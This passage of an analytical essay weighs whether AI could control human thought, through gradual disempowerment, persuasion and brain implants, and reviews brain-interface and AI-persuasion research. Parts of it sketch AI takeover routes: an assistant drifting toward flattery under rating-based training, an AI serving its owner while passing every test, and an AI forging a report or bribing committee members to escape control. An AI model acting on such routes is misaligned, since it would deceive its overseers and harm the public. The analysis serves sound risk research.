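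They argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to function. A government needs officials and taxpayers. A newspaper needs reporters, who can resign rather than write something false. As AI replaces human work and thought, institutions need people less. A newspaper written by AI, for example, has no reporters who might resign. Institutions therefore lose one reason to stay responsive to people.

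Culture has depended on people in a similar way. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post about the paper, highlights the point that cultures have had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive. If a village came to believe that farming was wicked, its people would starve or change their minds. If AI grew the food, the belief could last and spread to the next village. AI could also write pamphlets promoting the belief, so it would no longer need many people to pass it on. Harmful beliefs would lose this constraint even though nobody had set out to remove it.

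Selection can also change what an AI tells people, even if neither the company that trains it nor the AI itself intends the change. Suppose a company trains its assistant on users' ratings. Users approve of 52% of the answers that agree with them and 48% of those that don't, and each round of training multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by the ratio of those two figures. If the two kinds of answer start out equally common, agreeing answers make up about 69% of the total after ten rounds and about 92% after thirty. The numbers are invented, but Schneider describes the same tendency in real chatbots, which learn from feedback by users who prefer to hear their own views.

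An assistant that agrees with everyone would tend to preserve their differences of opinion, whereas Schneider warned in the Big Think interview that AI would make thought more uniform. Both could happen if assistants endorsed each user's conclusions but gave everyone the same few ways of arguing for them. People might also consult an agreeable assistant more often and come to depend on it.

The step from disempowerment to control of thought is less certain. An institution that no longer needs people has less reason to serve them, but it also has less reason to change their minds, as does an AI that no longer depends on them. Institutions would gain most from controlling people's thoughts during the transition, while people still vote but already get most of their information from AI.

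*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) illustrates what could come afterwards. It classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. In its modeled pathway, AI displaces people from their jobs and leaves them unable to afford basic necessities. They would have lost control of their society but not necessarily of their own minds.

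*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people could lose power without any AI seeking it, but argues that this would still depend on misaligned AI and is much less worrying than AI that does seek power. Part of the disagreement is over whose wishes count. If an aligned AI has to take account of everyone it affects, then one that serves its owner at other people's expense is misaligned, and the post is right that the loss of power depends on misalignment. The owner might never discover the misalignment, because the AI could follow its instructions in every test the owner ran.

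### Why people might resist

Schneider compares people growing reliant on chatbots to a frog in slowly heated water, which supposedly doesn't notice the danger until it is too late. In a footnote, she adds that a real frog apparently jumps out.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a similar objection to gradual disempowerment. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. In their account, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Real people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight over it. Some also respond to pressure by doing the opposite of what it pushes them to do.

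Expectations can matter as much as events. Jedlička gives the standard example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Fear of AI could likewise cause severe social conflict before AI had the powers people feared. He calls this a "social singularity", and it would disrupt the steady growth of influence that the gradual scenario assumes.

A simple model shows why the dispute depends on resistance to AI's influence. Let *x* be AI's influence over what people believe, from 0 for none to 1 for complete, and suppose it changes each year by *ax* − *bx*<sup>2</sup>. The first term is the feedback that increases influence, and the second is resistance, which grows faster than influence does. Growth stops at *x* = *a*/*b*. If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.2, influence levels off at one half. With no resistance, it would keep growing until it was complete.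 Jedlička objects, in effect, that the gradual scenarios assume no resistance.

But *b* may not stay fixed. If growing influence weakened people's resistance until *b* fell to 0.1, the levelling-off point would move from one half to 1. Jedlička's objection is therefore most convincing early on, while people can still notice the influence and compare their views with those of people it hasn't reached. The objection would be weaker if people learned about the danger, and about how many of their neighbours were worried, mainly from the AI they might want to resist. Competition would help, because a rival company could win customers by exposing the manipulation, provided its own AI wasn't doing the same.

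## The case that the scenario deserves little weight

A sceptic can agree that advanced AI is dangerous and still think that control of human thought is the wrong thing to fear. An AI able to control minds might have no need to do so. The technology might arrive too late to matter, or AI's influence over people might never grow into control. Even if a system wiser than humans came to guide what people think, the result might not be a catastrophe.

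### An AI that could control minds might not need to

The best-known argument that superintelligence could destroy humanity doesn't depend on the AI controlling human thought. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the reasoning in Bostrom's 2014 book, bases the takeover argument on three claims. A superintelligent AI would be able to bring every resource on Earth under its control. Its intelligence wouldn't determine its goals, so it could have almost any goal. And it would probably seek physical resources, because they help with nearly every goal. On this argument, people would lose their civilisation because the AI used the resources they live on for something else, whatever they believed about the AI.

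Others who fear an uncontrolled superintelligence reach a similar conclusion. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, they think switching one on before solving alignment would be irreversible and would probably end all human life. If everyone died, the AI would have no human minds to control.

Controlling a person's brain is also a roundabout way to get things done. An AI that could do it unnoticed could presumably also build a capable robot, which wouldn't need sleep or have opinions the AI had to change.

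How much weight the scenario deserves depends on how much danger control of thought adds. Suppose, with invented figures, that a misaligned superintelligence with plenty of robots has a 95% chance of taking over if it leaves people's minds alone and a 96% chance if it controls them. Control of thought then adds only one percentage point to the danger, even if the AI uses it.

The figures could be very different for an earlier, weaker AI. It would run in data centres that engineers could switch off, under laws that politicians could change. Such an AI might have a 2% chance of escaping human control without persuasion, and a 20% chance if it could win over the right people. Altman expects AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" well before it is superhuman at general intelligence, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI is already more persuasive than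 human experts in written conversation. The AI might not have to win over many people. In the less disastrous ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, so persuading two members of the majority to switch would have reversed the decision.

This reply supports a narrower fear than the original scenario. An AI that needed two votes could get them with a forged report or a bribe, and might need those two people for only a month. That could be enough to cause a catastrophe, even if the AI had no lasting ability to steer their beliefs.

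The sceptic's argument also assumes that the AI's goals have little to do with people. Developers train chatbots partly on users' ratings, and an AI that came to want approval for its own sake would have a reason to change people's minds, no matter how many robots it owned. But it might prefer to replace people with something that approved more readily, like the creatures in *AI 2027*. A human ruler with an obedient AI is a more ordinary case, since many rulers have wanted their subjects' loyalty as well as their labour.

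### The technology might be too hard or too late

Bostrom doubts that brain interfaces will make people superintelligent, and his 2014 book gives several reasons for expecting little from them. Readers of the forum post *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* quote and dispute those reasons. Bostrom is more confident about machines. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) called human-level machine intelligence very likely if science and technology kept progressing, and expected superintelligence shortly afterwards.

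Bostrom's first objection was the risk of surgery. Electrodes in the brain can cause infection, bleeding and cognitive decline, and they can shift out of place. In one study, Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on verbal fluency, selective attention, colour naming and verbal memory. Patients may accept such risks to escape a severe disability, but healthy people would need a very large benefit to justify them. Bostrom thought healthy people could get most of the benefits more safely by using their eyes and hands with a computer outside the body.

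Bostrom argued that a faster connection to the brain would do little for thinking unless engineers also upgraded the parts of the brain that interpret the data, which make up almost all of it. The retina can already send the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and the visual cortex is well adapted to making sense of them. Anyone who could build such an upgrade could also build a human-level AI, and would have no reason to implant it in a person.

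Bostrom also doubted that people could send thoughts directly from one brain to another, because brains don't store ideas in a common format. A device that translated between brains would probably be as hard to build as a human-level AI. He saw some promise in an experiment in which an implant strengthened rats' memory of which of two levers to press and improved their performance beyond normal. But he asked whether the method would work for more than a few memories.

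One of the forum's more hopeful readers pointed out that a competent chess player with a laptop could beat both the best humans and far more powerful computers, so a hybrid of brain and machine might also do better than either. Another reader wasn't sure that a brain interface would improve such a team. Another argument for interfaces focuses on output, since people take in far more information than they can type or say.

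*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that this would help as much as it seems. Jiang draws on a survey by Zheng and Meister, who estimated that people make the choices that affect a task's outcome at only about 10 bits per second. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes many fine movements each second but may decide what to do next only a few times. More electrodes could record her movements in greater detail without helping her decide sooner. Zheng and Meister suggested, half in jest, that typing through a Neuralink device with very many channels might be about as fast as a phone call. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* notes that they expected their claim to upset many people. Jiang adds that nobody yet knows whether the brain contains a faster stream of plans that an interface could reach.

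Neuroscientists who work on enhancement are cautious too. In *Can neurotechnology revolutionize cognitive enhancement?*, Violante and Okyere (2024) write that most attempts have produced small effects, typically in the laboratory. They think trial and error has nearly reached its limit and that a major advance requires a better understanding of the brain. They cite the novelist Stanisław Lem, who wrote that an inventor could arrive at a dynamo by tinkering, but not at an atomic reactor.

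In *HYBRIDMINDS*, Buthut, Starke and colleagues (2024) report similar views from a 2023 conference in Berlin. Niels Birbaumer, a pioneer of non-invasive interfaces, opposed implants in healthy people because researchers know too little about the long-term effects. Gerwin Schalk, another pioneer, argued that most demonstrations never scale up to mass use and pointed to high costs and long development times. The philosopher Michael Pauen warned against ambitious predictions because nobody knows enough about how individual brains work to replace their functions reliably.

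AI is advancing faster than brain implants. Musk's 2017 timetable for giving healthy people brain interfaces has slipped, and Neuralink may still be years from its first implant in a healthy person. OpenAI, by contrast, has reported large gains in its agents' research skills within months. If superintelligence arrives within a few years, hardly anyone will have an implant for it to use.

Much of this evidence concerns whether implants can make people cleverer, but a device that fails to do that could still make them more docile. The estimate of 10 bits per second offers little protection, because a yes-or-no decision carries at most one bit. An AI would need to change very little of the city reviewer's output to get her to sign, although it might have to change a great deal in her brain. Birbaumer himself feared that enhancement devices with strong effects on the brain's reward system could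 make users passive and indecisive, like the hero of the novel *Oblomov*. Their passivity could make them less likely to resist someone trying to give them a particular belief, though it wouldn't give them one by itself.

A capable AI might also speed up the research. Suppose a safe, precise two-way implant needs 15 years of research, then 5 years of following patients to see whether it harms them. If AI made the research ten times faster, it would take 18 months, but the whole project would still take six and a half years. These numbers are invented, and the tenfold speedup may be too optimistic, since much brain research involves waiting for experiments on living brains. But a ruler who didn't care about safety could skip the follow-up.

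An AI that influences people through conversation doesn't need surgery, so these difficulties don't affect it. If, as Bostrom argues, people can get most of the benefits of AI by using their eyes and hands with a screen, an AI may be able to get much of its influence over them the same way.

### Influence might never become control

Sceptics can accept that AI influences people and still argue that this influence stays well short of control, because a person's friends, habits and other sources of information keep influencing her too.

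The AI researcher Yann LeCun makes a version of this argument in an interview that *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down into premises. He expects that an AI trying to persuade someone will end up talking to that person's own AI assistant, which will be at least as intelligent. The assistant would block manipulation much as an email filter blocks spam. LeCun also argues that breakthroughs have always led to countermeasures, and that advances in AI spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

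People may also become harder to persuade. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes the danger of "super-persuasion" seriously but suggests that people who know that AI can argue well for almost anything may grow more sceptical of all arguments. Similarly, people who know about deepfakes can distrust images from sources they don't recognise.

Users of present brain interfaces still largely direct them. Jiang points out that a device may detect a word the user only considered, read silently or tried to suppress. The user has to select and confirm the word before the system can treat it as speech. Jiang also argues that nobody can simply upload a skill. A cyclist's balance depends on her own muscles, senses and body, so copying her brain activity into someone else wouldn't enable him to ride. Stimulation might help him learn faster, but he would still have to practise. A sceptic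 might hope that beliefs are equally hard to install, but Jiang leaves open whether an interface could write facts or ideas directly.

These protections may weaken as the gap between AI and human abilities widens. LeCun's filter works only if the assistant is about as capable as the attacker and loyal to its owner. A less capable assistant might find a manipulative message convincing too and let it through. A very capable one would decide much of what its owner heard, so anyone who took it over would have more influence over the owner than an ordinary advertiser has had.

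Stubbornness can also do harm, because a person who distrusts every clever argument may ignore a true warning. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that such distrust could undermine the use of AI to improve reasoning and stop people from taking new ideas seriously. If voters had already put a bad system in charge, their resistance to persuasion would help keep it there.

A user may also direct less and less of what her interface does. Jiang notes that software can speed up communication by predicting what the user intends, so she makes fewer explicit selections. Suppose a letter she writes herself contains 500 bits' worth of choices. If her assistant offers four drafts and she picks one, she supplies only 2 bits, because log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2. She approves the letter, but the assistant makes most of the choices in it. She could still reject all four drafts, which matters if she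 is paying attention.

A wider gap in ability matters more in tasks that leave more room for skill. A superintelligence would beat anyone at chess, but a careful child could draw with it at noughts and crosses, because perfect play always leads to a draw. If persuasion is more like chess, people's resistance to today's AI is weak evidence of how they would fare against a much better one. If it is more like noughts and crosses, even a superintelligence might do little better than a skilled human. Tests on current systems can show whether AI is getting more persuasive, but not where the improvement will stop.

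The sceptic can also argue that a weak AI couldn't control human minds and a superintelligence wouldn't need to, so the scenario requires a period when AI can already steer people but still depends on them. Altman's forecast about persuasion implies that there will be such a period, but not how long it will last. Over decades, an AI might shape a whole generation's opinions, but in a few weeks it might have time to do little more than win an important vote.

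### Guidance by a wiser system might be no catastrophe

Even if an AI came to guide human thought, people might be better off. A patient often takes her doctor's advice without being able to check it, and she is usually right to. A superintelligence might understand her health, her finances and even her wishes better than any human adviser could.

In the most hopeful version, the AI would pursue what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2004 called humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, so far as their wishes agreed. Nobody knows exactly what those wishes would be, so the AI would have to keep improving its estimate.

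People might hand over control gradually and willingly. They could start with traffic and medical diagnosis, move on to public budgets, and keep the decisions that mattered least to the AI. If the AI governed well, later generations might see human government as something people endured only because they had no better option.

Vinding, in *Thoughts on AI pause*, criticises a tendency to assume that people will either lose control of AI and die out or keep control and have a good future. Human control doesn't guarantee a good future, since people have run slave plantations and started world wars without AI. Losing control doesn't always mean extinction either. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, and an AI that guided people wisely might cause neither. Someone who thinks self-government is a large part of that potential would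 disagree, even if everyone under the AI's guidance were healthy and content.

The sceptic is right that control of thought isn't catastrophic by definition. But people living under such guidance might be unable to tell whether it was good for them. Their approval would be weak evidence of that if the AI had shaped their judgement, as with the city reviewer's signature. Gesnot makes the related point that democracy relies on informed consent, so it has a problem if AI can systematically influence people's decisions.

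Consent is worth more if people give it before the influence begins. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens, and told them to ignore whatever he said while the song lasted. People could agree to an AI's guidance in advance, set limits on it and decide what would end it. But Ulysses knew he would be tied up only until his ship was out of earshot. Permanent guidance would have no such end, and it would also bind later generations who had never agreed to it. Consent in advance is also difficult if the handover is gradual. By the time people voted on whether to let the AI run public budgets, it might already have spent ten years advising them on how to vote.

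Some evidence doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. An outsider could check whether child deaths or murders had fallen. These would be real achievements, but a good farmer also keeps his animals healthy and safe, so such figures can't show whether people would have chosen that life if the AI hadn't shaped their wishes.

Some people think a superintelligence could be good only if it served humanity's considered wishes, but they see no way to bring that about. They expect almost any superintelligence to seek power and resist being switched off, because both would help it achieve whatever goal it had. A partial, voluntary handover could then become permanent and forced. They also suspect that humanity's considered wishes include remaining in control of its own future. If so, an AI couldn't take over permanently and still give people what they wanted.

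People could also put off the choice. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* describes a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from disaster and debates what a good life and a good society would be. People might eventually decide they wanted a wiser system to guide them. If they reached that decision with AI help, it would be more convincing if they had used rival systems and some of those who agreed had used no AI.

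## What brain interfaces can read and change today

Sceptics doubt that brain interfaces will be good enough in time to matter, and some of that doubt can be tested. A device that controlled thought would have to run a closed loop, repeatedly reading what a person believes or wants and changing it in response. Doctors already use implants that do something similar for the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, but beliefs are much harder to read and change.

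### The people who have implants

Neuralink implanted its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, in January 2024 and had 21 participants two years later, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which compiles the company's own announcements. Its trials are open in four countries, and no health authority has approved any of its devices. In July 2026 the company released a video of a participant steering a powered wheelchair by thought. 钛媒体's *420亿估值背后* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the company, treats the video as a sign of what is feasible but says Neuralink still has to provide fuller evidence of safety, stability and effectiveness.

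Research groups elsewhere have worked with very few people at a time. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a review, found 112 studies of such implants published between 2000 and 2024, 71 of which had a single participant. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, notes that long-term follow-up is incomplete and that studies sometimes share participants, which means the number of studies overstates the number of patients. Neuralink says it has recorded no serious harm from its device, but Tu thinks the evidence doesn't yet justify calling any type of implant generally safe.

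### Decoding speech and movement

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a 45-year-old man who has used an implanted speech decoder at home for long enough to show how well it works in ordinary life. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) has paralysed him and made his speech very hard to understand. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls the muscles of speech. When he tries to talk, software estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sounds he is attempting. A language model then finds the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of 125,000, and the words appear on a screen. He can correct the text, and a synthetic copy of his old voice can read it aloud.

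He used the system for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present, produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, and kept a full-time job. In tests where he copied sentences from a screen, the decoder got over 99% of the words right when he tried to speak aloud, at about 31 words a minute. When he only mouthed the words, it got 96.5% right at about 50 words a minute.

Everyday sentences came out less accurately. He marked 53.3% as exactly right, corrected another 12.9%, and rated 26.1% as mostly right, which leaves about 8% wrong. Even if each word has a 96.5% chance of being right, a 20-word sentence has only a 49% chance of being right throughout, assuming the errors are independent.

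The language model also produces words he never chose. When the signal from his brain is unclear, the model fills in words that are likely in English, and one of his failed sentences came out as a request about "the premium waters for the anna doll". That error is obvious, but a wrong sentence that sounded natural would be easier to let through, especially late in the day. Card and colleagues did ask him to judge strictly, though, even distinguishing "cat" from "cats".

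He could use the same electrodes to move a cursor at 2.9 bits per second, a measure that combines speed and accuracy in selecting targets. Neuralink says that able-bodied people using a mouse reach 8 to 10 bits per second, and that several of its participants have reached that range. Some have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining movements of their ten fingers, according to the company. These are Neuralink's own figures, and its tests may differ from those Card and colleagues used.

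### How close this comes to reading thoughts

All these decoders work on attempted or imagined movement. Jiang warned that a device may pick up words a user only considered or tried to suppress, though detecting such words is still far from reading a belief. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay hosted by MIT, compares reading from the motor cortex to mending a broken wire between intention and action. Its claim that private thoughts in other regions "remain untouched" is a little too strong, given Jiang's warning.

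Other methods read brain regions beyond the motor cortex. The MIT essay describes an experiment in which software used functional MRI scans of these regions to reconstruct language that people heard or imagined. Participants could disrupt the decoding by thinking about something else. Even perfect decoding of the words in someone's mind would not be enough to establish whether they believed them, since an atheist can silently recite a prayer.

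Scalp electrodes can do less. In *Symbiotic brain-machine drawing via visual brain-computer interfaces*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a single electrode channel to reconstruct, in about two minutes, simple shapes that people were imagining. The person has to help by watching flickering patterns on a screen, while the software uses the brain's responses to decide where to put the next ones.

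A controller couldn't count on the user's help. *Consent in flux*, a paper on brain interfaces and informed consent, distinguishes three kinds of interface. Active interfaces need the user to perform a mental task, reactive ones need her to attend to something, and passive ones measure whatever her brain is doing. Passive interfaces can estimate how tired, attentive or overloaded someone is, but they do so unreliably. Mourad (2026) explains in *Closed-loop cognitive state control* that the signs of fatigue and workload vary from day to day and from device to device, and that software that learns them on one task often fails on another.

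### The UCLA copilot experiment

A weak brain signal can still produce a useful action if AI supplies what the signal lacks. *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee et al., 2025) describes a test of this at the University of California, Los Angeles. Four people, three healthy and one paralysed from the waist down, wore caps of scalp electrodes.

The paralysed man steered by trying to move his left leg, his right leg or both. A neural network extracted a direction from his brain signals, and a filter smoothed the noisy results into a movement. Scalp electrodes also pick up eye movements, so a decoder could learn to track where he was looking instead of which leg he was trying to move. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues trained the network on a task in which an instruction such as "Left Leg" could appear at any of eight places on the screen, so his gaze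 direction could not predict the instruction. They found no consistent sign that the trained network held information about the target's position.

In the first test, participants moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for half a second, within a limit of 24 seconds. An AI copilot, trained by trial and error over 1.2 million steps, helped guide the cursor. According to *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review, the copilot made the healthy participants 2.1 times as fast at hitting targets and the paralysed man 3.9 times as fast.

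In the second test, they steered a robotic arm above a table with four blocks and four crosses, which a camera located. When the arm came within 2.54 centimetres of an available block or cross, the copilot picked up or put down the block by itself. In the simpler version of this test, they moved one block to one cross in each attempt.

| Participant | Successes without the copilot | Successes with the copilot |
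|---|---|---|
| Paralysed man | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Healthy participant 1 | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Healthy participant 2 | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Healthy participant 3 | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

The longer version required moving all four blocks in a set order. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that the paralysed man finished it in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and couldn't finish it without. The review puts his success rate on this version at 93%, far above the 31% in the table. One reason is that participants could pick up a misplaced block and try again, whereas in the simpler version the attempt ended as soon as they put the block down anywhere.

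Lee and colleagues selected these participants partly for success. They tested two other people with paraplegia for a day but didn't continue with them because their attempted leg movements didn't show up clearly enough in the recordings. The results therefore suggest what a copilot can do for someone whose signals are already usable. The experiment also didn't test enhancement, since the healthy participants could have moved the blocks by hand in a few seconds.

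### How much of the action was his

The paralysed man steered for about 90% of the distance. Each block lay 28 centimetres from the nearest cross, and the copilot took over only for the last 2.5 centimetres. But that was the harder part, and he had failed at it in all 32 attempts.

It makes more sense to ask who chose the block and the cross. If he had contributed nothing and the arm had wandered at random until it passed over a block and then a cross, it would have found the right pair one time in 16, since there were four of each. That is about twice in 32 attempts. He succeeded ten times, so his intentions did affect the result. But they supplied little information, since choosing one block out of four takes only 2 bits.

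The copilot had no goals of its own, but it could override him if it inferred his goal incorrectly. In his first four runs at the longer task, it used a rule that took account of the direction he was steering. Under this rule, the arm twice failed to put a block down on a cross it had reached and once picked up the wrong block. He lost between 5 and 18 seconds each time. The simpler rule that replaced it used only distance, so the arm might still have grasped a block even if the user changed her mind when it was two centimetres away.

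Eduardo Fernández, a biomedical engineer quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis*, says the AI helps "without taking control away from the user". That seems true of the choice of block but less true of the final grasp. He also notes that the study had one patient and that its tasks weren't meant to resemble daily life. At home, dozens of objects might be within reach, and the copilot would have to guess among many more goals from the same faint signal.

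Some devices intervene even earlier. *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* describes four people with implants in the motor cortex. Software monitored the implant signals for activity that tends to come before a cursor goes off course, and used it to damp the cursor's movement. Three of the four already hit more than 90% of their targets without it. A false alarm would slow a movement the person wanted to make, though they would see the cursor slow down and could continue the movement.

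### Changing the brain

Far more people have implants that stimulate the brain than implants that let them control a computer. *Payers, Proof, and Public Trust* (Jha, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that deep brain stimulation has treated more than 244,000 patients since American regulators first approved it in 1997. In people with Parkinson's disease, pulses from implanted electrodes reduce tremor, stiffness and slowness of movement.

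Newer versions form a closed loop. The device measures a rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles per second in the subthalamic nucleus, a small brain region. This rhythm strengthens before symptoms appear, and the device responds by raising the current. Mourad cites a randomised trial from 2024 in which patients switched between adaptive and ordinary stimulation, and calls it the clearest proof so far that the feedback itself helps. Responsive implants for epilepsy work on the same principle.

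Stimulation can also affect mood and character. At the Berlin conference that Buthut and colleagues summarised, the philosopher Fred Gilbert described patients whose emotions, impulse control or sense of self changed after deep brain stimulation. The MIT essay says that adaptive stimulation for depression already acts on mood circuits in real time, and claims, without citing an experiment, that the step from there to nudging people "has no practical obstacles". Lifting someone's mood might well make her agree to a proposal she would otherwise have refused, but she might agree just as readily to the opposite one, so a controller who wanted a particular decision would need to do more than lift her mood.

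Other kinds of stimulation change other things:

- **Memory.** Violante and Okyere mention recent studies that combined recordings from inside the brain with electrical stimulation and got results good enough to suggest that prostheses for damaged cognition may be on the way. In Bostrom's example of the rats and the two levers, the implant strengthened a memory the animal was already forming. Creating a memory of something that never happened would be a different and harder task.
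- **Touch.** Some artificial limbs send signals into the nervous system to restore sensation. Stanisa Raspopovic, an engineer who spoke in Berlin, said that users felt more connected to these limbs, moved better and had less phantom pain. This does put new content into a person's experience. A false sensation could mislead her about what her hand was touching, but she could look.
- **Ultrasound.** Focused ultrasound might both record and stimulate activity deep in the brain. To make it very precise, surgeons have to remove a piece of skull, which rules out casual use.

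One device can also both read brain activity and stimulate the brain. A stroke patient has controlled a computer with the same implant that stimulated their brain to help them recover movement. *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Cortec, which makes the implant, believed this was the first documented case. The case shows that the hardware for a two-way link exists, but the evidence comes from one patient and concerns movement.

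Animal experiments come closest to remote control. *Construction, Control, and Application of Cyborg Animal* describes rats that people guided through three-dimensional mazes. The operator imagined a movement, a computer decoded it from his brain activity, and electrodes in the rat's brain delivered the matching command. The rat wasn't free while the operator steered it from moment to moment, but following these commands need not have given it any lasting desire to go a particular way.

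Healthy people have so far gained little beyond small effects in the laboratory. Violante and Okyere expect larger gains to come first to people with an injury or disease, who have more to regain and for whom surgery is easier to justify.

### Feeling like the author

People who use these devices every day often stop noticing them. Neuralink's participants begin by trying to move a hand, but the company says that within minutes they stop thinking about the hand and the cursor goes where they want. The ALS patient preferred his implant to the communication aids he already had, and used it for an average of nine and a half hours a day once his carers could start it without a researcher.

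Other patients have felt less like themselves. Gilbert described changes in character and a "burden of normality", in which patients struggle to adjust to life without their symptoms. He thought it mattered a good deal whether patients had control over the device. He also discussed a forced removal, like that of the Australian epilepsy patient's implant, and suggested that people can come to depend on a device for their sense of who they are. These individual cases don't show how common either experience is among patients with closed-loop stimulators or predictive implants.

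*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026) argues that highly automated systems reduce users' sense of empowerment. The system it describes lets people control kitchen robots at three levels of automation, from steering with some assistance to leaving the whole job to the machine.

Feeling like the author of an act is weak evidence of being its author, though. *Consent in flux* argues that a device that comes to feel like part of the body can undermine the user's informed consent to it. A cursor that always went where its user wanted would soon feel like her own, but so might one that went somewhere slightly different, as long as its movements were always plausible. The ALS patient's ratings are better evidence, because he knew what he meant to say before the text appeared and compared each sentence with that. A patient whose stimulator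 has changed her mood can't make that comparison, because she has no record of how she would have felt without it.

### A proposal to control states of mind

Mourad proposes using the closed loop to help people concentrate. The proposal is a hypothesis, and Mourad reports no device, trial or simulation. The system would use a person's behaviour, body and brain signals to estimate whether she was focused, overloaded or tiring. It would then step in before her work suffered, perhaps by suggesting a breathing exercise or giving her a reminder. It would need to estimate her state first because a reminder that could help when her attention was drifting would interrupt her when she was absorbed.

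Its central part is a forecast, *p*(*x*<sub>*t*+Δ</sub> | *x*<sub>*t*</sub>, *u*<sub>*t*</sub>, *τ*<sub>*t*</sub>), the probability that she will be in a particular state a short time from now, given her present state *x*, the system's intervention *u* and her task *τ*. Mourad claims only that interventions would shift these probabilities, not that they would determine her state.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a worker has a 10% chance of losing focus in any minute when she is focused, and a 20% chance of regaining it in any minute when she is distracted. Over a long day she is focused 0.2 / (0.1 + 0.2), or 67%, of the time. If the system halves her chance of losing focus, this rises to 0.2 / (0.05 + 0.2), or 80%. A gain of that size would be worth having, but she would still be distracted for a fifth of the day.

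Mourad also lists findings that would defeat the idea. The signs of a good state might not recur reliably in the same person, or might change too late for anyone to act on them. Interventions timed to a person's state might do no better than sham ones or ordinary rest. The trouble of using the system might outweigh its benefits. Some precedents are encouraging: automation that responded to operators' physiological signals improved their performance at supervising uncrewed vehicles and in realistic air traffic control.

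The stated aim is "cognitive state sovereignty", meaning a person's control over her own best cognitive states. In the design, however, the system picks each intervention instead of the user, and an employer could set the target. Even then, the loop would regulate only how well she concentrated, so she could read a report with full concentration and still reject it. The loop could do more harm if combined with persuasion. A system that detected when she was too tired to argue could deliver its message then, though the message would still have to persuade her.

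### From mood to belief

Brain stimulation works for tremor because one rhythm in one brain area roughly tracks how bad the symptom is, and one adjustable current reduces it. None of this research has found a comparable signal for approval of the government, or a place to stimulate that would raise or lower that approval. Both may be hard to find because, according to Violante and Okyere, thinking seems to depend on patterns spread across networks of brain regions, without a one-to-one match between pattern and function, and the same input can have different effects at different times.

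The evidence that devices can change people is very strong for movement, enough to worry about for mood, and thin for attention. For belief and value, the only evidence is side effects, such as the changes in impulse control that Gilbert described. These deserve to be taken seriously because they suggest that a current in the wrong place can alter what a person cares about. But the doctors didn't choose these changes, so they don't show that a device can steer someone's values in a chosen direction.

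An experiment could overturn this assessment. Researchers would pick a specific opinion in advance and randomly assign patients to have it strengthened, weakened or left alone, without telling the patients or the people testing them who was in which group. If opinions moved in the assigned directions, a general lift in mood couldn't explain it, because that would tend to push everyone the same way. The patients' unrelated opinions would have to stay the same, and the change would have to last for some weeks, even after conversations with friends who disagreed. Such a result in even a dozen patients would make control through an implant a serious possibility, if another laboratory could repeat it.

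## How far AI already shifts beliefs and judgement

Researchers have already run a version of that experiment using conversation instead of an implant. Thousands of people have taken part, since participants only need to type on a website.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI 2027* imagines an AI that wins over nearly everyone in power. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tests something much more modest, whether present AI can out-argue people who are very good at arguing. Volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about a topic unrelated to politics.

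The researchers tried hard to find humans who could win. They held a persuasion tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the best tenth. They recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the policies, and paid them for about eight hours of research. They also hired canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations. The best performers in these groups could earn up to £1,000.

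| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best of the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During eight hours of coaching, the debaters saw how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's views and what the AI would have written in their place. They improved so little that it could have been due to chance.

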